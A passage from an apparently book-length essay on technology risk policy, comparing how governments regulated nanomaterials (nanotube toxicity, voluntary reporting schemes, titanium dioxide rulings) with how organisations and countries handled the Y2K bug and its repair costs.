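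HM Government's *Response to the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering report* (2005) summarised the evidence. Some materials appeared to be more toxic as nanoparticles, possibly because of their greater surface area, but nobody knew how generally this was true. To be harmed, people also had to come into contact with enough of the particles in a harmful form, which seemed unlikely if the particles were fixed inside a tennis racket or a computer chip.

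### A moratorium or more research

The ETC Group had been calling for a moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles since mid-2002, according to its press release *Nanotech* (2004). The group's *Size Matters!* (2003) pointed out that regulators did not test a nanoscale ingredient if they had already approved the same substance in larger particles. It also cited two recent studies in which carbon nanotubes damaged the lungs of mice. Consumers were already rubbing nanoparticles on their skin, and workers were making them by the tonne.

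The complaint about untested ingredients was sound, but a ban on all synthetic nanoparticles was much too broad a remedy. It would have treated a coating on spectacles like a dusty powder in a factory. For most of the products it covered, the ban would have cost a lot and brought almost no benefit.

In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their working group, led by the Cambridge engineer Ann Dowling, included scientists, engineers, social scientists, ethicists and people from two public interest groups. The academies reported in July 2004 that many nanotechnologies posed no new risks, and that almost all the concern was about manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes that could move freely. They dealt with grey goo in an annex. They did not back a moratorium, but they wanted laboratories and factories to treat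 free nanoparticles as if they were hazardous, and regulators to treat nanoscale versions of existing chemicals as new substances.

The government responded in February 2005 with a research programme. Ministers said they needed to understand the materials before they could regulate them proportionately, and did not want to "overburden industry with regulation" while the technology was young. They also wanted Britain to remain competitive. This choice was reasonable if the research took place, but in 2007 the government's own science advisers found that it had been spending only about £600,000 a year on the toxicology and the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials.

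Companies had commercial reasons to want some safety work. *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?*, by the law professors Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott, quotes an Intel executive who told a Senate subcommittee in 2005 that nanotechnology must not follow the path of GM organisms. In his view, companies had introduced GM organisms before anyone paid enough attention to safety, and the public's reaction had then held back their commercial use.

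The reaction to a German bathroom cleaner in 2006 showed how quickly the public could turn against nanotechnology. Within days of the launch of "Magic Nano", dozens of people complained of breathing problems and several went to hospital. Some activist groups called for an immediate worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology. The German government then announced that the product contained no nanotechnology, and attention faded. Marchant and colleagues observe that the injuries were the same whatever the cause, but seemed to matter to the press and campaigners only while nanotechnology was the suspected cause.

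### Long nanotubes in mice

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a cylinder, and a multi-walled nanotube is several such cylinders nested inside one another. Nanotubes are strong and light and conduct electricity well, so manufacturers add them to plastics and batteries. Some are long, thin, stiff and durable, like asbestos fibres.

In 2008 Craig Poland, of the University of Edinburgh, and colleagues tested whether carbon nanotubes act like asbestos in the body. According to National Geographic's *Carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos*, they injected low doses of four nanotube samples, two long and two short, into the abdominal cavities of mice, and gave other mice long or short asbestos fibres. The abdomen has the same kind of lining as the outside of the lungs, where asbestos causes mesothelioma. The team then rinsed out the cavity to look for immune cells and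 proteins that indicate inflammation, and examined the lining.

Long nanotubes and long asbestos fibres caused inflammation and granulomas, small scar-like clumps of immune cells, but the short fibres and the short or tangled nanotubes did not. All the nanotubes were carbon, so their basic chemistry could not explain the difference. Andrew Maynard, one of Poland's co-authors, gives a mechanical explanation in Science News' *Asbestos-like nanotubes*. A macrophage cannot stretch around a stiff fibre longer than about 15 micrometres, so the fibre pierces and kills it. The dying cell triggers inflammation, which attracts more macrophages that die in the same way.

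The experiment lasted only seven days, far too short for cancer to develop. Injection also bypassed the lungs, so the experiment did not show whether inhaled nanotubes would reach the lining, or whether workers were inhaling them. André Nel, a nanomedicine specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought the study was far from showing that nanotubes cause asbestos diseases, but he thought they clearly could do harm. He recommended precautions against inhaling the long ones. Maynard wanted people to assume that such materials were harmful until somebody showed otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on those who say they are safe, as the Wingspread campaigners wanted.

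Later evidence supported the warning for some nanotubes. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one stiff multi-walled type, MWCNT-7, as possibly carcinogenic to humans, mainly because it had caused mesotheliomas in rodents. The agency had too little evidence to classify other nanotubes. In 2016 Japanese researchers reported that rats breathing MWCNT-7 for two years had developed lung cancers, though not mesotheliomas, which partly answered the objection that earlier studies had relied on injection.

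The main American response was a workplace limit recommended in 2013 by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency. NIOSH advised that workers breathe no more than 1 microgram of carbon nanotubes or nanofibres per cubic metre of air, averaged over the working day. Graphite is also pure carbon, but the legal American limit for synthetic graphite dust fine enough to reach the deep lung is 5,000 times higher. Factories can legally exceed the NIOSH limit because it is only a recommendation.

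Nobody has linked a worker's cancer to nanotubes. That is not yet very reassuring, because mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure to asbestos, and few people handled large amounts of nanotubes before the 2000s.

### What companies volunteered

Britain's environment department, Defra, tried asking companies for information. It admitted that there was very little evidence for judging the risks, and wanted to collect enough to decide what controls were appropriate. It sent its proposal to more than 120 interested parties and received 37 replies. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering supported the scheme provided it did not delay the research they had called for.

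The scheme opened in September 2006 for two years. Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme* reports that a minister called it critical for as many companies and organisations as possible to take part. After 20 months there had been only nine submissions, with none in the latest quarter, according to *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* by the American lawyer Lynn Bergeson (2008). Defra resorted to paying for a telephone survey to find out more about the companies.

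The US Environmental Protection Agency opened a similar programme in January 2008. Under the basic part, a company sent in whatever it already knew about a material, including its properties, uses, hazards and safety measures. Under the in-depth part, it helped to plan and pay for new tests. EPA staff approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and spoke at over 30 meetings. The table sets Bergeson's British count for May 2008 beside the later British total and the American results from EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009):

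| Scheme | Date | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| British scheme | May 2008 | 9 submissions |
| British scheme | Late 2008 | 11 submissions (9 from industry, 2 from universities) |
| American basic programme | July 2008 | 16 companies and associations, 91 materials |
| American basic programme | December 2008 | 29 companies and associations, 123 materials |
| American in-depth programme | December 2008 | 4 companies |

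To find out how much was missing, EPA staff compared the submissions with a trade catalogue of nanomaterials and an inventory of consumer products. They estimated that companies had not reported about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale, and nearly two-thirds of the chemicals those materials were made from. These figures are rough, because both databases included suppliers' claims that had not been checked, and some of the products, such as cosmetics, were outside the law the EPA was applying. But even a large error would leave most of the market unreported.

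Most companies told the EPA what their materials were and what they used them for, but very few sent the information it most needed, such as studies of toxicity or of what happens to the particles in the environment. Because only four companies volunteered for testing, the agency concluded that most were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily.

The EPA nevertheless called the programme successful. It had learned which materials were close to market and what protective equipment companies used, and had found several makers of nanotubes and related carbon molecules who were legally required to file notices. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* (2009) was more critical because the agency had obtained only limited information on a small fraction of the potentially toxic nanomaterials in use or in development. Both judgements are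 fair, since the programme was useful as a quick survey of the industry but could not show which materials were safe.

Incentives probably explain much of this. A company that tests its product pays for the study and may find something that frightens customers or brings lawsuits, while a competitor that doesn't test avoids both. Small companies may have had no data to send, and others worried about trade secrets. The companies that did report were probably among the more careful, so their answers could make the industry look safer than it was. The same problem arises when frontier AI developers report on their own systems.

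### Deciding what counts as a nanomaterial

Replacing voluntary requests with legal duties meant deciding which materials the duties covered. American law requires a company to notify the EPA before it makes a new chemical, but the agency decides whether a chemical is new by its molecular structure, regardless of particle size. Titanium dioxide in 20-nanometre particles is therefore legally the same substance as the pigment in house paint. Carbon nanotubes have a different structure from graphite, and in October 2008 the EPA confirmed that they were new chemicals.

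Because the rules treated new chemicals differently from existing ones, some nanomaterials faced real controls and others almost none. Between January 2005 and the end of 2008, the EPA reviewed more than 50 notices for new nanomaterials. Where it saw a need, it required gloves and respirators, restricted uses and releases, or demanded tests. The voluntary programme was partly meant to gather information on nanoscale versions of existing chemicals, which no one had to report to the agency.

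The European Union started with cosmetics. Under rules that took effect in July 2013, makers must put the word "nano" in brackets after each nanoscale ingredient on the label, and in most cases must notify the European Commission six months before selling the product. The rules cover only manufactured materials that do not dissolve or that persist in the body. A nanoscale droplet that breaks up on the skin needs no "nano" label, which makes sense because it no longer behaves as a particle.

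In 2011 the Commission recommended a broader definition of nanomaterial for European law. A material qualifies if at least half of its particles, counted by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. A powder would therefore qualify if half its particles were 50 nanometres across and the other half 1,000 nanometres across. The small particles would make up only about 0.01 per cent of its weight, because each large particle would weigh as much as 8,000 small ones.

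American regulators set their threshold by weight. In 2017 the EPA required companies to report once on the composition, production volume, uses, exposure and existing health data of nanoscale materials already on the market, and to give 135 days' notice of new ones. The rule excludes materials in which less than 1 per cent of the particles by weight are between 1 and 100 nanometres, so it would not cover the powder in the example. It applies only to materials whose small size gives them a new property, exempts companies with annual sales below $11 million, and does not require new tests.

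Europe's general chemicals law, REACH, changed more slowly. It already covered nanomaterials in principle, but a company could register a substance without saying much about its nanoscale forms. Since January 2020 manufacturers and importers have had to describe these forms and show that the safety data apply to them. A company that makes or imports less than a tonne of a substance a year does not have to register it, so registration does not cover some materials that workers handle in small amounts.

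France made reporting compulsory in 2013 and received more than 3,400 declarations from about 670 companies and other bodies in the first year. The comparison with Britain's 11 submissions is imperfect because French distributors also had to report and the French definition covered common industrial powders such as carbon black, but differences in definition can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

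Marchant and colleagues drew five lessons for such rules from earlier technologies. They wanted regulators to maintain public trust, to avoid treating new technologies more harshly than old ones without evidence, to update rules as the technology changes, to consider social and moral concerns, and to agree on standards across countries. They acknowledged that the first two can conflict, since restrictions that reassure the public may discriminate against a harmless product.

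Rules could reduce that tension by targeting the feature that causes the harm. A limit on long, stiff, durable fibres would apply equally to asbestos and to nanotubes with those properties, but not to tangled nanotubes. The Commission's size definition includes many harmless powders and does not consider stiffness, so it is more useful for deciding who has to report than for deciding what to ban.

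The advice to update rules also suits nanotechnology. Marchant and colleagues proposed giving rules expiry dates or compulsory periodic reviews, because Congress may not return to a subject for decades. An earlier working paper by Marchant, in *Lessons for New Technologies*, is less convincing on nanotechnology. It rejects the precautionary principle and proposes a voluntary government programme to certify that companies have tested their products. A certificate might help sales and so attract more companies than the EPA did, but only four companies had agreed to the EPA's in-depth testing.

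### Titanium dioxide in food and in the lungs

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment found in paints, toys, medicines and food. The food version, E171, made sweets, icing and chewing gum whiter. Up to about half of E171's particles by number can be smaller than 100 nanometres, which puts it near the boundary of the European definition of a nanomaterial.

The European Food Safety Authority found no clear cause for concern about the pigment titanium dioxide (E171) in 2016, but asked for more data. In 2021 it decided that E171 was no longer safe as a food additive because it could not rule out that the particles damage DNA, and if they do, no amount is certain to be harmless. It had not shown that the pigment caused cancer in people. The EU has banned E171 in food since August 2022, according to *Titanium Dioxide (E171)* by the law firm CMS.

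Other regulators looked at much of the same evidence and disagreed. In 2022 Health Canada found no conclusive evidence that the additive harmed people, and Australian and New Zealand regulators also saw no reason for concern. An expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies reached a similar conclusion in 2023. Many of the worrying experiments used smaller particles than those in food, or broke up clumps that digestion may leave intact. The other regulators gave more weight to studies in which animals ate the food-grade pigment, including a two-year American test that found no cancers even at 5 per cent of the diet. The European authority thought such studies left too many questions about DNA damage unanswered.

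The ban can be reasonable even if the Canadians are probably right. E171 makes food look better but has no nutritional value, so consumers lose very little without it, and even a small chance of harm may justify banning it. Lawmakers still allowed titanium dioxide in medicines, where replacing it would have meant reformulating thousands of products and risking shortages. Bradford Hill applied the same reasoning to drugs and cigarettes. The main weakness is that manufacturers may choose substitutes that nobody has examined as closely.

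The dispute over the cancer label was separate and concerned inhaling the dust. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025) gives the history. In 2016 French officials proposed classing titanium dioxide as a presumed carcinogen by inhalation. The European Chemicals Agency's risk committee supported a weaker category the next year. The Commission adopted that category in 2019, classing powders as suspected carcinogens if at least 1 per cent of their particles were 10 micrometres or smaller. Germany's risk assessment institute, the BfR, stresses in *ECJ upholds overturning of titanium dioxide's classification as "probably carcinogenic when inhaled"* that the classification applied only to particles people could breathe into their lungs.

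Manufacturers and users sued. Their strongest argument concerned a study in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing large amounts of the dust. At a high enough dose, any poorly soluble dust can fill the macrophages until they stop clearing the lungs, and the tumours may then come from the overload. To judge whether this had happened, the committee had to estimate how much space the particles took up. The companies considered the density it used too high because the particles form clumps with gaps inside them. If half of a clump is empty space, the same mass of dust takes up twice as much space in the macrophages.

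In November 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification, finding that the Commission had made a manifest error in relying on the study. France and the Commission appealed. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, the Court of Justice's adviser recommended in February 2025 that they should win. The Court of Justice ruled against them on 1 August 2025. It held that the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself which density was appropriate, a question for scientists. But it upheld the annulment because the committee had failed to consider all the relevant factors.

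The European Chemicals Agency then withdrew the classification, so companies no longer have to print the cancer warning, as Chemistry World's *Titanium dioxide loses EU carcinogen label after court ruling* reports. The campaign group foodwatch called the judgment contradictory and feared that industry would use it to challenge other classifications. The judges had not found the dust harmless, and the food ban remained in force.

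Limiting workers' exposure to dust helps them more than arguing over how to label it. In 2011 NIOSH recommended limits of 2.4 milligrams per cubic metre of air for fine titanium dioxide and 0.3 milligrams for the nanoscale form. Employers can meet these limits with ventilation and masks, whether the tumours come from the substance itself or from overloaded lungs.

### What the modest rules cost and missed

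Grey goo was a false alarm that did little harm because governments did not act on it. It mainly drew attention away from the risks of ordinary dust. Drexler complained that scientists who wanted to distance their work from grey goo had also wrongly denied that molecular manufacturing was possible.

The alarm about nanoparticles was partly warranted. Most nanomaterials have not turned out to be unusually dangerous, but at least one type of nanotube causes cancer in animals, by a mechanism toxicologists already suspected from asbestos. A moratorium on all nanoparticles was not justified in advance, but gloves, respirators and ventilation for people handling loose nanotubes were justified even before 2008, because they cost little and a repeat of the asbestos disaster would have been terrible.

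Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the rules' total cost. Companies that had to describe their materials, print a word on a label or fit better filters could still sell their products, so delay did far less harm than it did with GM crops. Compulsory reporting would have been almost as cheap in 2005 as it was later. Governments could have required it without deciding that any material was dangerous, and the fact that they didn't know what was on sale was a reason to do so.

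American regulators did not require general reporting on nanomaterials until 14 years after the ETC Group complained that nobody was testing them. Much of the information from that period may be impossible to recover. If long nanotubes do cause mesothelioma in people, most cases from the early factories will appear in the 2030s or later. Doctors will then need to know who breathed the fibres in 2008, and how much, but the voluntary schemes collected very little information that could help establish this.

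## Y2K repairs and the countries that did little

Regulators of nanomaterials had trouble finding out what was on the market, and computer owners in the 1990s had a similar problem with the Y2K bug. They knew what the bug was and when it would strike, but not how many of their machines had it or which of those mattered. Because the computers were already in use, governments and other owners had to decide how much to spend on checking and repairing old systems before 1 January 2000, rather than whether to hold back a new technology.

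### Two missing digits

Programmers began leaving out the first two digits of the year when computer memory was expensive. According to Archives of IT, which records the history of British computing, a kilobyte of memory inside a processor still cost $176 in 1975. Few programmers expected their work to be in use 25 years later.

Two-digit years cause no errors when both dates in a calculation fall in the same century. To find a child's age, a program subtracts the year of birth from the current year. For a child born in 1995, the correct calculation in 2000 is 2000 − 1995 = 5. With two digits it becomes 00 − 95 = −95, and a program that ignores the minus sign gets 95. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), the software engineer Martyn Thomas describes how payroll software at Berlin's German Opera treated a child born in 1995 as a 95-year-old and denied the parents a family subsidy. A video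 shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for one film, which is 36,500 days' rental at $2.50 a day.

Programmers had two main ways to repair such software. They could expand every year to four digits, which solved the problem permanently but required changing the programs, the stored data and every connected system together. Or they could keep two digits and have the program infer the century from a fixed rule, for instance by reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This was cheaper, but it worked only until the end of the chosen range.

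### Chips in lifts and sprinklers

Banks could read their own programs, but embedded systems, the small computers built into lifts, pumps, medical devices and factory machinery, were much harder to check. Owners often didn't know where the chips were, and usually had to replace a faulty one rather than repair it. The most frightening predictions, of long power cuts and failing water supplies, depended heavily on these devices failing.

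Thomas cites a British government estimate that the world had about 7 billion embedded systems in 1996. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a rate of 0.001 per cent, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. If both rates applied to all 7 billion systems, the expected number of failures would have fallen from 140–210 million to 70,000.

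The National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, a study of the US Air Force's preparations, explains why so few chips were dangerous. A device was dangerous only if it contained a chip that relied on a built-in date, the chip mishandled the year 2000, the device's function depended on the century, and its failure affected something important. A sprinkler may use the hour and the day of the week, but not the century. The economist John Quiggin adds in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) that changing a battery would reset the date in many such devices, so a machine that depended on the date would already have been failing.

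The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and roughly three of those (4 per cent) had a fault. Kraft considered every controller critical because an unmonitored production line might undercook food. It therefore had a good reason to look for those three faults, while an office with a suspect fax machine risked much less.

### Disclosure duties and two laws

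Most of the response was companies and public bodies paying to inspect, repair or replace their own equipment. The Senate committee estimated total American spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999) gives a similar figure from the White House budget office, $8.4 billion in federal spending from 1996 to 2000. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion, but Thomas warns that the evidence for them is poor.

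Governments pushed this spending along mainly by making companies report on the problem. In August 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, issued its *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998), which set out what companies should tell investors. A company had to report on Y2K if it had not finished assessing its systems, or if the consequences would be material to its business. Managers had to judge those consequences as if they were making no repairs, so expecting to fix everything in time did not excuse a bank from reporting.

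The report had to cover the company's readiness, the cost of the work, the remaining risks, and the company's plans in case systems failed. The SEC's chairman wrote to executives at more than 9,000 companies to draw their attention to this requirement (SEC's *Chairman Levitt Sends Letter to Public Companies re Year 2000 Disclosure* (1998)). Earlier guidance from SEC staff had raised the share of annual reports containing the phrase "Year 2000" from 10 per cent in early 1997 to 70 per cent about a year later. But when the staff read the filings of 1,023 companies, they found that many gave investors too little detail.

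Companies were also reluctant to share technical findings with one another, because a customer might sue over a statement that turned out to be wrong. But sharing could prevent expensive damage. On 31 December 1996, the control system at an aluminium plant shut down because its software could not handle the 366th day of a leap year, damaging equipment. Operators at a sister plant in Tasmania heard about it in time, switched to manual control and saved millions of dollars.

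Congress tried to remove the fear of lawsuits in October 1998 with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998). It protected people who shared information in four ways:

- In most private lawsuits, nobody could use a company's labelled Y2K statement against it to prove that what the statement said was true.
- Somebody suing over a false statement had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the company had known it was false, meant to deceive or been reckless.
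- Federal agencies could ask for information in confidence. They could not pass the answers to others or use them in a civil lawsuit without the provider's consent.
- Competitors could cooperate on repairs without breaking antitrust law until July 2001, provided they didn't fix prices, divide up markets or organise boycotts.

The protection did not stop regulators from enforcing existing duties, and it did not cover advertising to consumers or, in securities cases, documents filed with the SEC. A company could therefore be frank with other engineers but could still be held liable for misleading its shareholders. The law did not make suppliers entirely forthcoming. In 1999 the hardware maker QLogic was still telling customers that its products would be compliant only if everything else in their computers was.

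The second law, the *Y2K Act* (1999), dealt with damage from the failures themselves. It applied only to failures before 1 January 2003, and anyone planning to sue had to give notice first (FindLaw's *White House Signs Y2K Act Limiting Liability*). In most cases each defendant would pay only for its own share of the damage. Congress also limited claims for lost profits and, for companies with fewer than 50 full-time employees, capped punitive damages at the lesser of $250,000 or three times the compensation (FindLaw's *Clinton-Congress Compromise Y2K Legislation to Muffle Litigation Fireworks Temporarily*).

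### Anderson's survey of Cambridge University

Ross Anderson, a computer security specialist at Cambridge, first encountered the Y2K bug in 1986 while working for a British bank. His boss realised that a new accounting package would start to fail as 2000 approached, first on 180-day deposits, then on 90-day deposits and finally on ordinary current accounts. The directors had already approved the package and refused to reconsider, and the bank later spent a large sum on repairs.

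Anderson had also learned to distrust predictions of disaster. Companies selling backup computers had claimed for years that the average firm could not survive long without its systems. In the 1990s IRA bombs destroyed the computers of many London firms, but there were no reports of any going out of business. Even so, in 1996 his worry about the bug influenced his choice of a house in the country with a wood stove and a well.

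In July 1998 he gave Cambridge's departments and colleges his estimates of what might happen in Britain, which he reports in *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999):

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Serious national disruption, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours or a failure of the banks | 5% |
| Lesser disruption, such as local utilities failing in some areas | 15% |
| Disruption caused indirectly by business failures abroad | 60% |
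| No measurable damage to the economy | 20% |

Anderson meant the 5 per cent only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and as a reason to make a contingency plan. He thought his view was fairly typical of engineers working on the problem. He was also puzzled by the differences in spending. His local water company was spending about £30 million, while a similar company in the north of England was spending about 1 per cent of that.

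The university then surveyed its equipment, which ranged from hotel-style kitchens to particle accelerators and was spread across more than a hundred departments and institutes and about thirty colleges. Each department, institute and college listed its systems, identified the essential ones, and tested them or asked the supplier about them. The results came back early in 1999, and most systems were fine.

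The faulty devices fell into five groups. Most needed somebody to reset the date by hand after the new year. Some, such as a heart recorder whose tapes doctors interpreted at once, would show a wrong date that nobody used. A few were instruments that researchers had built themselves, and a late repair would inconvenience only those researchers. Others would have failed without software corrections, which the manufacturers supplied in time. This group included all the affected major equipment, such as magnetic resonance scanners. The last group could not be corrected and had to be removed. It included several radiation counters, two door-entry systems and three burglar alarms.

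Anderson found nothing in this last group that would have caused a catastrophe if the university had ignored it until January. If an electronic lock fails, somebody can fit a metal one in half an hour. The returns probably exaggerated the problem, since some departments asked to replace computers that others planned only to reset, and one asked for a microwave oven for its staffroom. He called the effort "instructive rather than effective" and concluded that the university would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing.

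Listing the systems first was a good way to learn before spending heavily. It costs far less than replacing them, and it reduced the uncertainty that had made the 1998 estimates so wide. Anderson published his conclusions on 11 December 1999, so he wasn't relying on hindsight. But Cambridge benefited from manufacturers' fixes that it had not paid to develop, and a university can postpone lectures, while a bank can't postpone payments. Anderson still thought that a big company, perhaps a bank, might collapse.

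He also criticised how Britain had gathered information about equipment. Hundreds of hospitals wrote separately to the same manufacturers and received the same evasive letters. A central clearing house could have asked each question once, but the government's Medical Devices Agency had refused to run one because it could not verify the information.

### Italy, South Korea and the firms that waited

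Differences in effort between countries created something close to a natural experiment. British firms such as BT and Unilever were spending hundreds of millions of pounds while, according to Anderson, comparable firms in South Korea and the Czech Republic did nothing. Both groups used similar equipment, so he reasoned that they could not both be right. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was.

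Many people in English-speaking countries expected the countries that had done little to suffer. In November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a semi-official British body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments announced plans to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some countries.

Very little went wrong in the countries that had done little to prepare. Telecom Italia sent out bills for the first two months of 1900, and a South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900, according to the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*. Some Italian court computers got prisoners' dates wrong by a century, and the heating failed in about 900 South Korean homes. The United States, which had prepared far more, had late Medicare payments, double charges on some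 credit cards and trouble with a spy satellite system. Most small businesses in rich countries also had little trouble, including many that had made no repairs.

Nobody was required to report failures. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain and Australia, had officially reported none, although reliable news services had described some. Companies may have hidden many small faults, but they could not have hidden a national power cut, so the comparison with countries that did little is good evidence against the worst predictions.

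Italy's experience is weaker evidence that repairs were unnecessary, because Italy did spend money. Thomas quotes an estimate of $2.5 billion for 1999 alone, against $34 billion in the United States. Dividing by the number of telephone lines, a rough measure of how much each country relied on electronics, gives about $97 a line in Italy and $195 in the United States. But Americans had spent heavily before 1999. If Italy had spent very little before then, and the American total was $100 billion, Italy spent only about a sixth as much per line overall.

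### What the quiet of 1999 could show

Quiggin argues that most of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted, including most of the estimated A$12 billion spent in Australia, and that people could have seen this before 2000. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting systems already had to handle the new dates. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35 per cent of failures would occur in 1999, which implied roughly twice as many in 2000. No critical system was reported to have failed in 1999, even at poorly prepared organisations, so the same ratio implied no critical failures in 2000. Quiggin concludes that by mid-1999 the right policy for most systems was fix on failure, meaning repairing them only if they failed.

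The argument is strong for accounting and payroll, where programs had to handle future dates. It is weaker for equipment that reads only the current date, since a faulty controller would work normally until midnight on 31 December. Seeing no failures also does not prove that the expected number was zero. If failures are independent and three are expected in a year, there is about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. The record of 1999 was therefore compatible with five or six critical failures in 2000, but hardly with the collapse of society.

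Timing limits how much money this insight could have saved. On the figures above, Americans spent about two-thirds of their total in years other than 1999, and much of the 1999 money had gone by the summer. To avoid most of the waste, managers would have needed to be sceptical in 1997 or 1998, when the evidence was worse and Anderson still put the chance of serious national disruption at 5 per cent.

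### Faults found, faults missed

Thomas thinks the repairs were a major success. He is an interested witness, since he led Deloitte & Touche's international Y2K consulting for several years, but he is also a well-informed one. His list of faults that people caught in time includes:

- British Rapier anti-aircraft missiles that would not have fired
- an error on BP's oil platforms that the company thought serious enough to justify its whole Y2K programme
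- about one in ten Visa card terminals, which could not handle cards expiring after 1999
- a Swedish nuclear reactor that shut down when engineers set its computers to 1 January 2000.

The list proves that the bug was real and not confined to accounts departments. It is weaker evidence of how bad the consequences would have been. The Swedish reactor shut down, as a reactor should when its computers malfunction, and Quiggin points out that engineers generally design dangerous equipment to fail safely. Visa found its problem because cards with the new dates were already in circulation, and then pressed banks to correct their terminals, which was close to a fix-on-failure approach.

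In the worst known failure in Britain, a pathology computer system in nine hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Some whose pregnancies were at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Nobody noticed the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw an unusual number of babies with the condition. Fix on failure does not work when a system keeps producing plausible but wrong answers, because no one knows it has failed.

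Repairs also caused failures. At the changeover, a faulty correction left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and a further fix left it with very little data for several days. An Australian utility could no longer issue accurate bills after a badly managed replacement of its systems. It ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it.

Thomas attributes the latecomers' good luck to work that others had already done. Early starters pressed manufacturers to correct standard products, and everyone who bought or updated those products afterwards got the correction. The Conversation makes the same point about South Korea, Russia and small businesses. Early starters also paid to develop tools that searched programs for dates automatically. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations,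 repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996 and a few cents later.

Quiggin replies that Italy could not have borrowed the results if engineers really had to check vast numbers of devices one by one, and that if waiting for others worked so well, Australia should have waited too. The first reply is a fair criticism of the device-by-device checks, but a correction to a standard product works wherever that product is used. The second is probably right for Australia and for small organisations anywhere. It could not have been right for everybody, because somebody had to build the tools and find the faults, and no company that processed millions of payments a day could be sure that others would finish in time.

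### Payment systems and microwave ovens

Much of the disagreement comes from judging the repairs all together. The repairs as a whole may have been worth a great deal even if the last tenth were worth nothing. A bank that repaired its payment system and then paid consultants to inspect its kitchen appliances could truthfully say that its Y2K programme had prevented a disaster, even though the inspections contributed nothing.

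The break-even test shows how quickly the value of checking can fall. Suppose it costs $50 to check a device, and finding a fault prevents any harm it would have done. If 2 per cent of devices are faulty, finding one fault takes an average of 50 checks and costs $2,500, so checking is worthwhile if the average failure would cost more than that. If 0.001 per cent are faulty, finding one takes 100,000 checks and costs $5 million. When the estimated rate for embedded chips fell from 2 per cent to 0.001 per cent, it still made sense to check a reactor or a hospital ventilator, but not sprinklers.

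The Air Force kept checking anyway, and one audit agency's position was "If it's got power, check it." Staff checked inventories that included Toyota Land Cruisers, refrigerators and traffic lights, and bases with identical equipment each inspected their own. One officer told the National Academies' researchers that he had wasted ten months of his life. Staff may have changed up to half of the computer equipment on the inventory, but probably only 2 to 5 per cent of the ordinary infrastructure. Those percentages include replacements that were overdue for other reasons, such as generators dating from 1948.

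Critics and defenders of the Y2K repairs partly agree. Quiggin, looking back after 25 years, accepts that the repairs were a success for large organisations whose critical systems relied on correct dates. During the preparations, he sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports, whose staff were told to check the microwave ovens. Thomas admits that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the danger. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment that had never contained a clock, so that customers would have to buy new models. Anderson later told the BBC that without any preparation "lots of stuff would have broken", but that most of the damage would have been minor and easy to repair.

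On this evidence, repairs to banking, payment, hospital and power systems were justified in advance, and many of them probably in hindsight. Checks on equipment that could fail harmlessly were hard to defend even in 1998, because a wrong date on a microwave oven would clearly hurt nobody. A great deal of ordinary office software fell between these extremes, and for it a modest inventory like Cambridge's, followed by repairs to whatever failed, would usually have been enough.

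Nobody knows how the hundreds of billions were divided between these categories. The Senate committee judged all the American spending necessary, arguing that the consequences of inaction were too dire to justify a lesser effort, but it did not compare the programme with a cheaper one limited to critical systems. Australia's 17-page official account contained no cost-benefit analysis. The software engineer Anthony Finkelstein complained to the BBC that no one had compared the number of computer failures in January 2000 with the number in a normal month. Quiggin's judgement that most of the money was wasted is plausible, but he had no breakdown of the spending to prove it.

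Some of the Y2K spending was also useful for other reasons. Many organisations made a complete list of their computer systems for the first time, removed duplicates, and learned which suppliers they depended on. These benefits offset some of the waste, although organisations could have made such a list without checking appliances such as refrigerators for Y2K faults.

### Why so few people argued for less

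A manager who proposed fix on failure in 1998 had little to gain. If nothing went wrong, the company would save some money, but colleagues who had wanted a full programme could say they had only been careful. If something did go wrong, people would blame the manager. A manager who approved every check ran almost no risk, because people would credit a quiet new year to the repairs. Quiggin considers this imbalance a better explanation than lobbying by consultants, who took advantage of the alarm but had not created it.

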